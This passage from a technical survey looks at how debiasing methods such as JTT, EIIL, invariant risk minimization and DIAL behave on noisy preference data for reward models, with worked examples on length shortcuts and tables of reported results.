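One third of the error set is mislabelled, compared with 11% of the remaining pairs. Although labels are flipped at random, flipped pairs are more likely to enter the error set, because most pairs truly favour the longer response and so most flips produce a label that favours the shorter one. Mislabelled pairs carry 28% of the total weight with an upweight factor of 5, and 22% with the balancing factor of 1.5.

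The increase from 20% to 28% looks modest, but the extra weight is concentrated where it does the most damage. A formula from Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the recorded label favours response A over response B. Let w_A be the weight of the pair if the label favours A, and w_B its weight if the label favours B. The margin for A that minimizes the weighted loss is

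log(p / (1 − p)) + log(w_A / w_B).

Suppose the final model can recognize the better response perfectly. Under ordinary training the two weights are equal, and the best margin for the better response is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Random noise makes the model less confident, but it still ranks every pair correctly.

JTT with a factor of 5 shifts the margin by log 5, about 1.61, in favour of the shorter response. The better response's margin rises from 1.39 to 3.00 when it is the shorter one and falls to −0.22 when it is the longer one. The final model therefore ranks the shorter response higher in all 10,000 pairs and gets about two thirds of them wrong, even though it could have ranked them all correctly.

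The reversal happens whenever the upweight factor exceeds (1 − η)/η, where η is the share of flipped labels. That limit is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. With a factor of 1.5, the model in the example still ranks everything correctly. The calculation assumes an identification model that uses only length and a final model that averages over similar pairs. A large network can memorize individual labels, which may weaken the effect.

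### JTT with deliberately corrupted labels

Oh and colleagues tested this on images by flipping labels at random, using the settings that Liu and colleagues chose for JTT. The table gives worst-group accuracy. END is the method developed by Oh and colleagues.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
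| Waterbirds, LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, LfF | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

At 20% noise, JTT's accuracy over all Waterbirds images was 13.5%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so the network had learned largely reversed labels. The formula predicts this reversal for the factor of 100 that Liu and colleagues used on Waterbirds. If the identification model classifies an ordinary group of images correctly, the flipped labels in that group get 25 times as much total weight as the correct ones. The formula also predicts a reversal at 10% noise, but JTT's average accuracy was still 67.0%, so the formula overstates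 the damage at that noise level.

Label noise did little harm to ordinary training in these tests, and reward models seem to tolerate random noise too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels at random lowered the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B from 84.3% to 75.7%. Noise that ordinary training would mostly average out can thus become a serious problem once a method concentrates weight on the mislabeled examples.

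### Noise-robust training does the opposite

Researchers who work on noisy labels usually assume that low-loss examples are labeled correctly and that high-loss examples are suspect. They downweight, discard or relabel the high-loss examples. Ahn and Yun describe this approach and the treatment of shortcuts as "exact opposites".

Research on group robustness and research on label noise share a loss function. LfF biases its first network with generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 to limit the influence of wrong labels.

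Ahn and Yun tested noise-handling methods on coloured digits, where 1% of the images opposed the colour shortcut and 10% had noisy labels. On test images without the shortcut, ordinary training reached 39.2% accuracy and generalized cross-entropy reached 19.5%. Six of the seven methods did worse than ordinary training. The methods they examined more closely removed nearly all the noisy labels but also discarded many of the valuable images that opposed the shortcut.

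Wang, Zheng and colleagues ranked the HH-RLHF training pairs by preference strength, which is the average margin across their ten reward models. New reward models trained only on the weakest tenth of the pairs, or only on the next weakest tenth, scored below chance on validation data. When the labels in these two subsets were flipped, the new models learned useful preferences. JTT would keep the original labels and give most or all of these pairs several times their normal weight.

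GPT-4's judgments provide independent evidence that many of these labels were wrong. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, compared with 54.4% for pairs with strength near zero and 95.6% for the 500 strongest. But GPT-4 may share the reward models' shortcuts, since Pan and colleagues note that language models used as judges often favour verbose answers with factual errors. In the worked example, flipping the whole error set would correct 1,333 labels and introduce 2,667 errors. The share of wrong labels would rise from 20% to 33%, and the longer response would be chosen in every pair.

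More recent methods reduce the influence of suspect pairs without flipping them. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a symmetric one, meaning that the losses at m and −m always add up to a constant K. If random errors flip a share ε of the labels, the expected loss on a pair is

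(1 − ε) × loss(m) + ε × loss(−m) = (1 − 2ε) × loss(m) + εK.

If a loss's values at margins m and −m sum to a constant, flipping each label at random with probability ε below one half doesn't change which model minimizes the expected loss. The simplest example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m). At a margin of −3 its slope has magnitude 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the Bradley-Terry loss, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong hardly affects training.

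Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit should usually win. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 85.6% with the sigmoid loss and 73.9% with the standard loss. Their language experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss raised the policy's win rate against reference answers from 55.5% to 60.7%. Their proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, but they acknowledge that annotators make more mistakes when responses are similar. The assumption also fails when an annotator favours long answers.

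*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests label flips that depend on length, chosen to create a bias toward shorter answers. Its policy training method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs with large gaps, which contained more wrong labels in its diagnostic tests. On HH-RLHF, GAPO was more accurate than other noise-robust methods with both random and length-dependent flips.

Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total mismatch between paired items is as small as possible. They match the labelled responses to the model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. They require only a fraction of the data to be matched, so the procedure can leave out the examples that match worst. They report better reward models than earlier noise-handling methods produce. Like a mislabelled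 example, a shortcut-opposed one can match poorly because the model disagrees with its label.

Qu and colleagues learn a weight for each pair. In theory, weights learned from a trusted set of clean labels would exactly cancel the effect of the noise. They replace that set with a test of whether the model makes the same prediction after software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. In DPO experiments on summarization and Anthropic's dialogue data, the method improved results most at medium and high rates of random label flipping. The test would not expose a length shortcut, because a model that only compares response lengths would always pass it.

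### Attempts to separate the causes

Averaging margins over several models, such as ten, helps identify pairs whose margin changes sign from one training run to the next, which probably don't belong in the error set. Predictions on held-out data, as in XRM, help against memorized labels. But if the models share a shortcut, their predictions will all contradict the labels of both mislabelled aligned pairs and correctly labelled opposed pairs, so agreement among the models can't distinguish the two.

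Making the first model more biased does not keep mislabelled examples out of the error set either. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) uses several biased models to filter out likely opposed examples before training the final biased network, so that its mistakes follow the shortcut more closely. But even a model that follows the shortcut perfectly gets every mislabelled aligned example wrong.

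END, the method in Oh and colleagues' table, ignores the labels when it selects examples. It trains an identification model with a noise-robust loss and upweights the examples on which that model is least certain. A picture of a waterbird on land contains conflicting evidence, so the model's prediction is uncertain whatever the label is. Under Oh and colleagues' theoretical assumptions, the share of wrong labels is no higher among the selected examples than in the whole dataset. END also lowered the worst-group error on two datasets of drug-protein measurements with natural noise, where upweighting the highest-loss examples did not.

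Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB, also selects uncertain examples and then trains the final model with a noise-robust loss. It reached 91.8% on the coloured digits, compared with 63.2% for JTT. On photographs of human actions, DENEB reached 62.3% and JTT 55.7%. All the tests used images.

Selecting preference pairs by uncertainty works only if the identification model has learned something about quality. It would work in the table of six pairs, where the model is least confident when the shorter response is better, whether or not the label is correct. But a model whose predictions depend only on which response is longer is equally confident on aligned and opposed pairs. Selection by uncertainty also picks out pairs of similar length and quality, which have margins near zero. Most pairs in the training records of Singhal and colleagues had such margins, so near-zero pairs could easily outnumber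 the opposed pairs in the selection.

One can also correct the labels before building the error set. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) give each example the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. They explain that a noise-robust first model is not enough, because it rightly disagrees with a wrong label, which puts that example in the error set. They tested their correction with RAD and SELF, two methods that also build an error set but retrain only the network's last layer.

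With 20% noise on Waterbirds, relabelling raised RAD's worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 89.9%. SELF, which keeps only the highest-loss mistakes, had already fallen to 7.6% at 10% noise, and relabelling raised it to 89.6%. On the CivilComments text data with 30% noise, RAD improved from 54.4% to 78.6%. Relabelling relies on neighbours usually having the same true label, and Stromberg and colleagues took the representations from networks trained on clean data. Neighbours in preference data may not usually share a true label, because chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily when Wang, Zheng and colleagues plotted the internal representations of an ordinary reward model.

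For reward models, a developer could instead have careful annotators recheck the error set. In the worked example, they would recheck 4,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and if they made no mistakes, the share of wrong labels across all pairs would fall from 20% to 6.7%. But this would correct only the labels that wrongly favour the shorter response. The 667 that wrongly favour the longer response would remain, so the longer response would be the chosen one in 73% of pairs, although it is better in only 67%. To detect this discrepancy, the developer would have to give the same annotators a random sample of the other pairs.

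A small trusted dataset can also guide the sample weights. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the other training labels are flipped. The trusted examples need group labels as well as correct class labels, so someone has to know the shortcut first.

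## Invariant risk minimization and inferred environments

Just-train-twice and similar methods look for individual examples where a shortcut fails. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead compares parts of a dataset, called environments, and keeps the features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues explain the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, but cows have the same shape in both.

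Length could vary in the same way. Suppose the longer response wins 55% of the pairs in one batch of preference data and 65% in another batch of equal size. For a model whose only input is which response is longer, the best margin is 0.20 in the first batch and 0.62 in the second. Suppose also that the chosen response scores higher on some measure of quality in 75% of the pairs in both batches. For a model whose only input is which response scores higher, the best margin is 1.10 in both batches, so IRM would keep quality and drop length.

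Ordinary training on the pooled batches would settle at a margin of 0.41 for the longer response. Group DRO with the batches as groups would settle at 0.20, the best margin for the 55% batch, because that batch has the higher loss. No reweighting of the two batches can bring the longer response's share below 55%. IRM would settle at 0, which would also work better than either positive margin on a later batch in which shorter responses usually win.

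### The IRM problem and its practical version

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Φ gives an invariant predictor if one and the same w is optimal in every environment. For common losses such as cross-entropy, this means that the features carry the same information about the label everywhere:

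E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment 1] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, environment 2]

for every feature value h that occurs in both environments. The IRM problem is then

minimize, over Φ and w, the sum of the average losses in all environments,
subject to w being optimal in each environment, given Φ.

The constraint makes this hard to solve, because checking a single Φ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a simpler version, IRMv1. They let Φ produce the prediction itself and fix w at the number 1. If R_e(w) is the average loss in environment e after multiplying every prediction by w, IRMv1 minimizes

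sum over environments of [R_e(1) + λ × (slope of R_e at w = 1)²].

A slope of zero means that no small rescaling of the predictions would lower the loss in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

The best-known test of invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses coloured digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so even a classifier that identifies every shape correctly scores only 75%. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) reports a test accuracy of 13.8% for ordinary training and 65.5% for IRM.

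### The penalty for a reward model

Training a reward model on pairs reduces to training a classifier with a cross-entropy loss, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, so IRMv1 carries over directly. Multiplying all scores by w multiplies every margin by w. Within one environment,

R(w) = average of −log σ(w·m),
slope of R at w = −average of m·σ(−w·m).

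At w = 1, the squared slope gives the penalty:

penalty = (average of m·σ(−m))².

The term m·σ(−m) is positive for a pair that the model ranks correctly and negative for one that it ranks wrongly. It is 0.24 at a margin of +2 and −1.76 at a margin of −2. These terms cancel if the model is right on 88% of the pairs with margins of this size, and 88% is also the confidence, σ(2), that the model assigns to them. In general, the average inside the penalty equals

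average of |m| × (c − σ(|m|)),

where c is 1 for a correctly ranked pair and 0 otherwise. To avoid the penalty, a reward model needs scores on the right scale in every environment, so that its confidence matches its accuracy there, with large margins counting most.

For the length-only model with margin a, the penalty is a²(ρ − σ(a))², where ρ is the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. It is zero if a = 0 or if a is the best margin for that environment. If ρ is 55% in one environment and 65% in another, the penalty is zero in both only when a = 0.

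However, the pull toward zero is weak. At a = 0.41, the penalties sum to 0.0008. The best margin is still 0.36 with λ = 10, but falls to 0.05 with λ = 100.

A large λ can suppress the model's use of quality more than its use of length. Suppose quality is the model's only input, and the labels agree with it in 90% of the pairs in one batch and 70% in the other, because one team of annotators was more careful. The best margins for the better response are then 2.20 and 0.85. Ordinary training would give a margin of 1.39, but with λ = 100 the best margin is about 0.015. The theory of Arjovsky and colleagues excludes this case because it requires the expected label, given its true causes, to be the same in every environment. Differing error rates violate that requirement, and label noise in preference datasets varies widely.

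The penalty also vanishes when a large network memorizes its training data. If every training pair has a margin of +10, the penalty is about 0.0000002 in each environment, whatever features the network uses. Group DRO has the same weakness, which Sagawa and colleagues reduced by stopping training early.

### Inferring the environments

IRM needs to know which environment each example comes from. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, guesses this from the behaviour of an ordinary model. It has three steps:

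1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a number q between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment 1. Start from random values and adjust them by gradient steps until the frozen model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Draw an environment for each example from its q, then train a new model on the two environments with IRM or group DRO.

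Step 2 searches for the split on which the reference model is least invariant. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the shortcut, the split into aligned and opposed examples violates invariance the most. A new model then cannot rely on the shortcut if it is to perform consistently on both parts.

For preference pairs, step 2 has an exact solution. Write g for a pair's term m·σ(−m) under the frozen model. Apart from a constant factor, the quantity to maximize is

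|sum of q·g| + |sum of (1 − q)·g|.

This cannot exceed the sum of the sizes |g|, and reaches it when all pairs with positive g are in one environment and those with negative g are in the other. Since g is positive exactly when the model ranks the pair correctly, the environment with negative g is JTT's error set and the other is the rest of the data. EIIL and JTT then differ only in how they train the final model. A mislabelled pair that would enter JTT's error set therefore also enters EIIL's error environment.

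Creager and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a faster version of their algorithm, which split the CivilComments data into examples the reference model classified correctly and examples it got wrong.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | With known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
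| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |
| Census records with a reversed correlation | test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not reported |

On the coloured digits, EIIL did better than IRM with the original environments because its inferred environments differed more in how reliably colour predicted the label. That reliability differs by only 10 percentage points between the original environments, whereas an ideal inferred split puts all images in which colour agrees with the label on one side. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the final training step was group DRO, so those gains are not evidence for the IRM penalty. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also applied EIIL and found that, in most cases, the inferred environments differed significantly in their mix of groups.

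EIIL's success depends on what the reference model has learned. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in the coloured digits, which changes whether colour or shape is the better predictor. With more than 20% flipped, the ordinarily trained model learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, the ordinarily trained model learned shape and generalized well, while EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded one that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

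EIIL can help even when the reference model does not rely exclusively on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the reference model used both bird and background, and EIIL still helped. Stopping the reference model's training early increased the benefit. But the guarantee no longer holds when the reference model uses both features.

Reward models, too, usually rely on a mixture of shortcuts and quality. Suppose the reference model is as accurate on aligned and opposed pairs as the Qwen2.5-7B reward model of Zhao and colleagues, and 60% of the training pairs are aligned. The longer response is then preferred in 68% of the pairs in one inferred environment and 40% in the other, a far better contrast than most natural splits would provide. But the environments also differ in how well the model's estimate of quality predicts the label, because that estimate helped determine which pairs it got right.

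The worst case for EIIL is a reference model that already judges quality perfectly, trained on data in which 20% of the labels are flipped. Its errors are exactly the flipped pairs, so the better response wins every pair in one environment and loses every pair in the other. A model that is consistent across both must ignore quality, so EIIL would turn a good reward model into a useless one. Later work proves that a developer cannot rule out this case by inspecting pairs and labels alone.

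### How many environments IRM needs

IRM may need a great many environments, even when they are correct. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study data with two kinds of features. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the others, here the shortcuts, relate to it differently from one environment to the next. They assume unlimited data in each environment, so their results reflect the method rather than a shortage of examples.

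In the linear case, the best IRM solution uses only invariant features if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions, except in degenerate cases. With too few environments, some solution that uses shortcuts satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the ideal invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

With only two environments, IRM can accept a combination of two shortcuts even when it would reject each one alone. Suppose that in corpus A the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by 0.2 standard deviations in length and 0.6 in formatting, while in corpus B it exceeds it by 0.6 in length and 0.2 in formatting. IRM would reject either feature alone because its link to the label varies between corpora. But the sum of the two differs by 0.8 in both. If the features vary independently, a score for "longer and more formatted" has the same best weight in A and B, so IRM accepts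 it as invariant. Adding a third corpus would lead IRM to reject this score, unless the sum behaved the same way there too.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built from shortcuts alone can satisfy the constraint and beat the ideal invariant predictor in every environment where the shortcuts are informative enough. Arjovsky and colleagues had been more hopeful. Their theorem requires the number of environments to grow with the number of input dimensions, but two were often enough in their experiments.

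The non-linear result is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant one close to the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is tiny because it almost never departs from the ideal on training data. With 100 shortcut dimensions, one choice of the constants in their theorem limits the departures to about 4 examples in a million. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data has 161,000 training pairs, so a developer would expect fewer than one pair to reveal the difference. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor uses the shortcuts on nearly every example. If the shortcuts' correlation with the label has reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

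The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that training will find it. Its existence means that a low penalty does not guarantee invariance unless the training environments nearly cover the possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that, with such coverage, ordinary training or distributionally robust optimization should do about as well as invariant risk minimization.

Other work finds faults in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* traces failures on very simple problems to the gap between IRMv1 and the full IRM problem, and shows that IRM can generalize worse than ordinary training. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to spurious features when there are few training environments. It proposes extrapolating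 the penalty beyond the observed environments. Creager and colleagues cite a careful comparison on image tasks in which no invariant method consistently beat ordinary training.

### What could serve as environments in preference data

Environments are useful only if the shortcut's relationship to the label differs between them while quality's relationship to the label stays the same. Random halves of a dataset fail because these relationships don't differ between them. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create differences but may also destroy the invariance the method is meant to find. EIIL has this risk on preference pairs because its split depends on the label.

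Preference datasets often record who labelled a pair, which corpus it came from, what the prompt was about, which model wrote the responses and when. Each of these could define environments, but each is difficult to use in some cases.

Annotators are an obvious choice of environment if length sways some of them more than others. But they may also differ in their values. Suppose one annotator prefers the response with a safety warning in 70% of pairs and another in 30%. If the first annotator supplies three quarters of the labels, the response with the warning wins 60% of the pairs overall, and ordinary training gives it a margin of 0.41. IRM gives it a margin of 0, because no other margin suits both annotators. Some developers might want that neutrality, but IRM would treat any value the annotators dispute as a shortcut and make the reward model indifferent to it, without anyone having decided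 that it should be.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) recognizes this limit, noting that the approach fails when the underlying causal model differs between environments. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), which infers rewards from expert behaviour, allows for experts with different preferences by treating each as pursuing a perturbed version of one true goal. This assumption is reasonable for experts steering the same robot, but people who disagree about safety warnings may have no common goal behind their labels.

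Splitting by annotator can also miss a shortcut. If every annotator favors long answers equally, length predicts the label equally well in every environment, so IRM keeps length as a feature.

The labels in source corpora vary in how they relate to length, as the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues show. However, the labels in these datasets came from human comparisons, forum upvotes and a language model. People may upvote an answer because it is early or funny, so the labels may not all record the same judgement. Reward model accuracy also varied far more across the three datasets than the longer response's win rate did. If that variation reflects how closely the labels follow quality, the penalty would discourage reliance on quality more than reliance on length.

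Prompt domains differ in what makes a response good. Showing every step helps in a mathematical proof but is tiresome in small talk. A model that must treat step-by-step working or length identically in both domains loses a criterion that is valid in one of them.

The model that generated the responses is probably a better choice of environment. If the same annotators judge responses from several models without knowing the source, their standard should stay the same while stylistic habits vary. Habits that the models share are harder to handle. Language models learn from overlapping data, often with similar reward models, so annotators may prefer flattering responses about as often whichever model wrote them. IRM does not penalize a shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment.

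Environments defined by date mix several changes, including new annotators, new models and new instructions. If a developer begins asking annotators to favour responses that cite sources, the win rate of those responses might rise from 50% to 80%. IRM would treat citations as an unstable feature and stop the reward model from using them, even though the developer had asked for them. A passing fashion among annotators would produce the same change in win rate.

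The linear limit makes the choice harder still. A dataset may draw on five corpora, ten prompt domains or a dozen generating models, and a reward model may well have more shortcuts than that. Only annotators are likely to number in the hundreds, but each labels few pairs, so the slope estimated in any one annotator's environment is noisy.

### Attempts at invariant reward models

No published work appears to have applied the IRMv1 penalty or EIIL directly to a reward model's loss on preference pairs. The closest method works one stage later, on the policy. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) infers two groups of responses during reinforcement learning. A small classifier assigns responses to groups so that the groups' average returns differ as much as possible, and the policy learns to raise its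 overall return while narrowing that difference. The method also relaxes the penalty for drifting from the starting model on responses that the classifier rates as harder.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared it with a policy trained by standard proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a fixed drift penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the new policy won 40.4% of the comparisons and lost 25.9%, with the rest tied. Without the group-invariant part, it won 31.1% and lost 30.1%. On the helpfulness prompts, removing that part raised its losses from 6.7% to 19.5%.

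These results are not evidence about reward model shortcuts. The inferred groups separate responses by how easily the policy earns reward on them, and the reward model that supplies the returns is unchanged. If that model overrates long answers, a policy with equal returns in both groups can still earn those returns by writing long answers.

Several methods make the reward model invariant to shortcuts, but only to shortcuts that someone has named. PRISM, by Ye and colleagues, changes the Bradley-Terry loss so that the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by a larger margin when the two have similar shortcut features, such as similar lengths, because the shortcut cannot produce that margin. PRISM also penalizes the correlation between the score and each shortcut feature within a training batch. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains for scores that are statistically independent of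 a factor such as length. It acknowledges that independence is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance it wants, which requires the score to stay the same when only that factor changes.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tested DIAL, a method that doesn't require the shortcut to be named. DIAL uses labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled responses from a target domain. A shared language model, Gemma-2b, feeds two outputs. One is the reward, trained on the source pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other is a critic, trained to distinguish source from target responses by their internal representations. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is roughly the least work needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. The language model is trained to reduce that distance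 while the critic is trained to keep estimating it.

The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on the source labels and with one that had target labels. All figures are averages over the datasets or languages in each test. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
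|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL matched training on target labels in the translation test but did much worse than it on the essays. There, a simpler method that adds an ordinary text-generation loss on the chosen source responses reached a rank correlation of 0.562, slightly higher than DIAL's.

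IRM requires features to predict the label in the same way in each environment, whereas DIAL requires the features to have the same distribution in both domains. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that matching distributions can impose the wrong invariance, because the true causes of the label may be more common in one environment than in another. For a reward model, a perfect match would give both domains the same distribution of scores, even if one contained much better responses.

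The critic also fails to detect a shortcut that is equally common in both domains. For example, the longer of two English answers is usually still longer after translation into Korean, so matching English and Korean representations does little to stop the model from using length.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on an artificial shortcut. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, for instance a vegetable among four fruits. A model trained only on sets with four fruits can succeed with the rule "choose whatever is not a fruit", which fails when the other foods are all vegetables. The source-only model often scored no better than chance on new categories, whereas DIAL learned the intended rule from unlabelled examples. Wu and Choudhury also describe how DIAL could fail when the source task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find a fruit among vegetables. The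 network can make the two domains match by the critic's measure if it represents target vegetables as fruits and target fruits as vegetables, and it would then keep the rule "not a fruit". They suggest more diverse target data as a remedy.

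## Why the data alone cannot identify the shortcut

EIIL repairs a reward model if the reference model relies on a shortcut, but ruins it if the reference model relies on quality. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that a developer cannot tell which from the preference pairs alone. For any data pooled from several environments with no record of where each example came from, another process could have produced the same distribution of inputs and labels while making different features invariant, including some that were shortcuts in the original process. Collecting more data from the same sources does not help, because both processes would produce the same frequencies.

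### One dataset with two explanations

Lin and colleagues give an example with two binary features and a binary label. The translation into preference terms below is only an illustration. Suppose that one response in each pair is more correct and one is longer. The chosen response is the more correct one in 75% of pairs and the longer one in 85%, and the combinations have these frequencies:

| The chosen response is | Share of pairs |
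|---|---|
| more correct and longer | 0.6375 |
| more correct but shorter | 0.1125 |
| less correct but longer | 0.2125 |
| less correct and shorter | 0.0375 |

At least two processes produce this table:

- Length is the shortcut. Annotators pick the more correct response in 75% of pairs, in every batch. The chosen response also happens to be the longer one in 80% of pairs in one batch and 90% in another of equal size.
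- Correctness is the shortcut. Annotators pick the longer response in 85% of pairs, in every batch. The chosen response also happens to be the more correct one in 80% of pairs in one batch and 70% in the other.

A developer who knew which batch each pair came from could tell which process was at work by checking which of the two percentages stays the same across batches. Merging the batches removes that evidence.

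Ordinary training on the merged pairs gives a margin of 1.10 to the more correct response and 1.73 to the longer one, so the reward model picks the longer response whenever the two features conflict. Suppose JTT's identification model has learned only length. Its error set is then the 15% of pairs in which the shorter response won. Upweighting those pairs by a factor of 5.7 removes length from the final model, which then ranks by correctness alone. This helps if length was the shortcut, but it does harm if correctness was, because length is then the only feature that would have kept working in a new batch.

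Even an invariant feature can be a shortcut. In the second process, length is invariant because it directly causes the label, but a developer who wanted the labels to record correctness would still call length a shortcut, and nobody can work out from the labels alone what they were meant to measure.

### The same test on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on the coloured digits. Besides the usual version, in which colour is the shortcut, they built one in which shape is the shortcut and colour is invariant. The pooled training data had the same frequencies in both versions. In the test images of each version, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

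| Method | Test accuracy, colour is the shortcut | Test accuracy, shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the invariant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

A model that used only shape would score 75% in the first column and 10% in the second, and a model that used only colour would score 10% and 85%. EIIL scored close to the shape-only model in both versions, while ordinary training and LfF scored close to the colour-only model. Only IRM did well in both, because it was given the environments. EIIL averaged 42.5% over the two versions and ordinary training 47.3%, so a developer who didn't know which version they had would have gained nothing on average by using EIIL.

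*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for graphs, such as molecules. In the simplest case, each graph has an invariant part and a spurious part, and each part disagrees with the label in 20% of the pooled data. Swapping which part is invariant and which is spurious leaves the data unchanged, so any learning algorithm must fail under one of the two assignments.

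### The assumption that the shortcut comes first

JTT, LfF and EIIL have nevertheless improved worst-group accuracy on image benchmarks. Lin and colleagues attribute such successes to inductive bias, meaning assumptions built into the algorithm, the model or the data. For these methods, the main assumption is premise 1, that the network learns the shortcut before the real task.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for this in a simplified network. The network learns the shortcut faster at the start of training if

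β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s is the strength of the shortcut in the input, β_c is the strength of the core feature (the one that determines the label), and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 60%, a typical figure for length in preference data, it needs to be five times as strong. Preference labels are also an imperfect guide to quality. If they matched it in 75% of pairs, the same discount would presumably apply to quality, and length would need to be 2.5 times as strong.

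In preference data, then, length is a fairly unreliable guide to the label, and premise 1 depends on length being much easier to learn than quality. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested how much easier a shortcut has to be. They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s, with one function of the string as the core feature and a simpler function as the shortcut. When both functions were parities (whether a certain set of positions holds an even or odd number of −1s) and the shortcut used far fewer positions, the networks learned the shortcut first. JTT and a related method, Spare, then found the shortcut-opposed examples.

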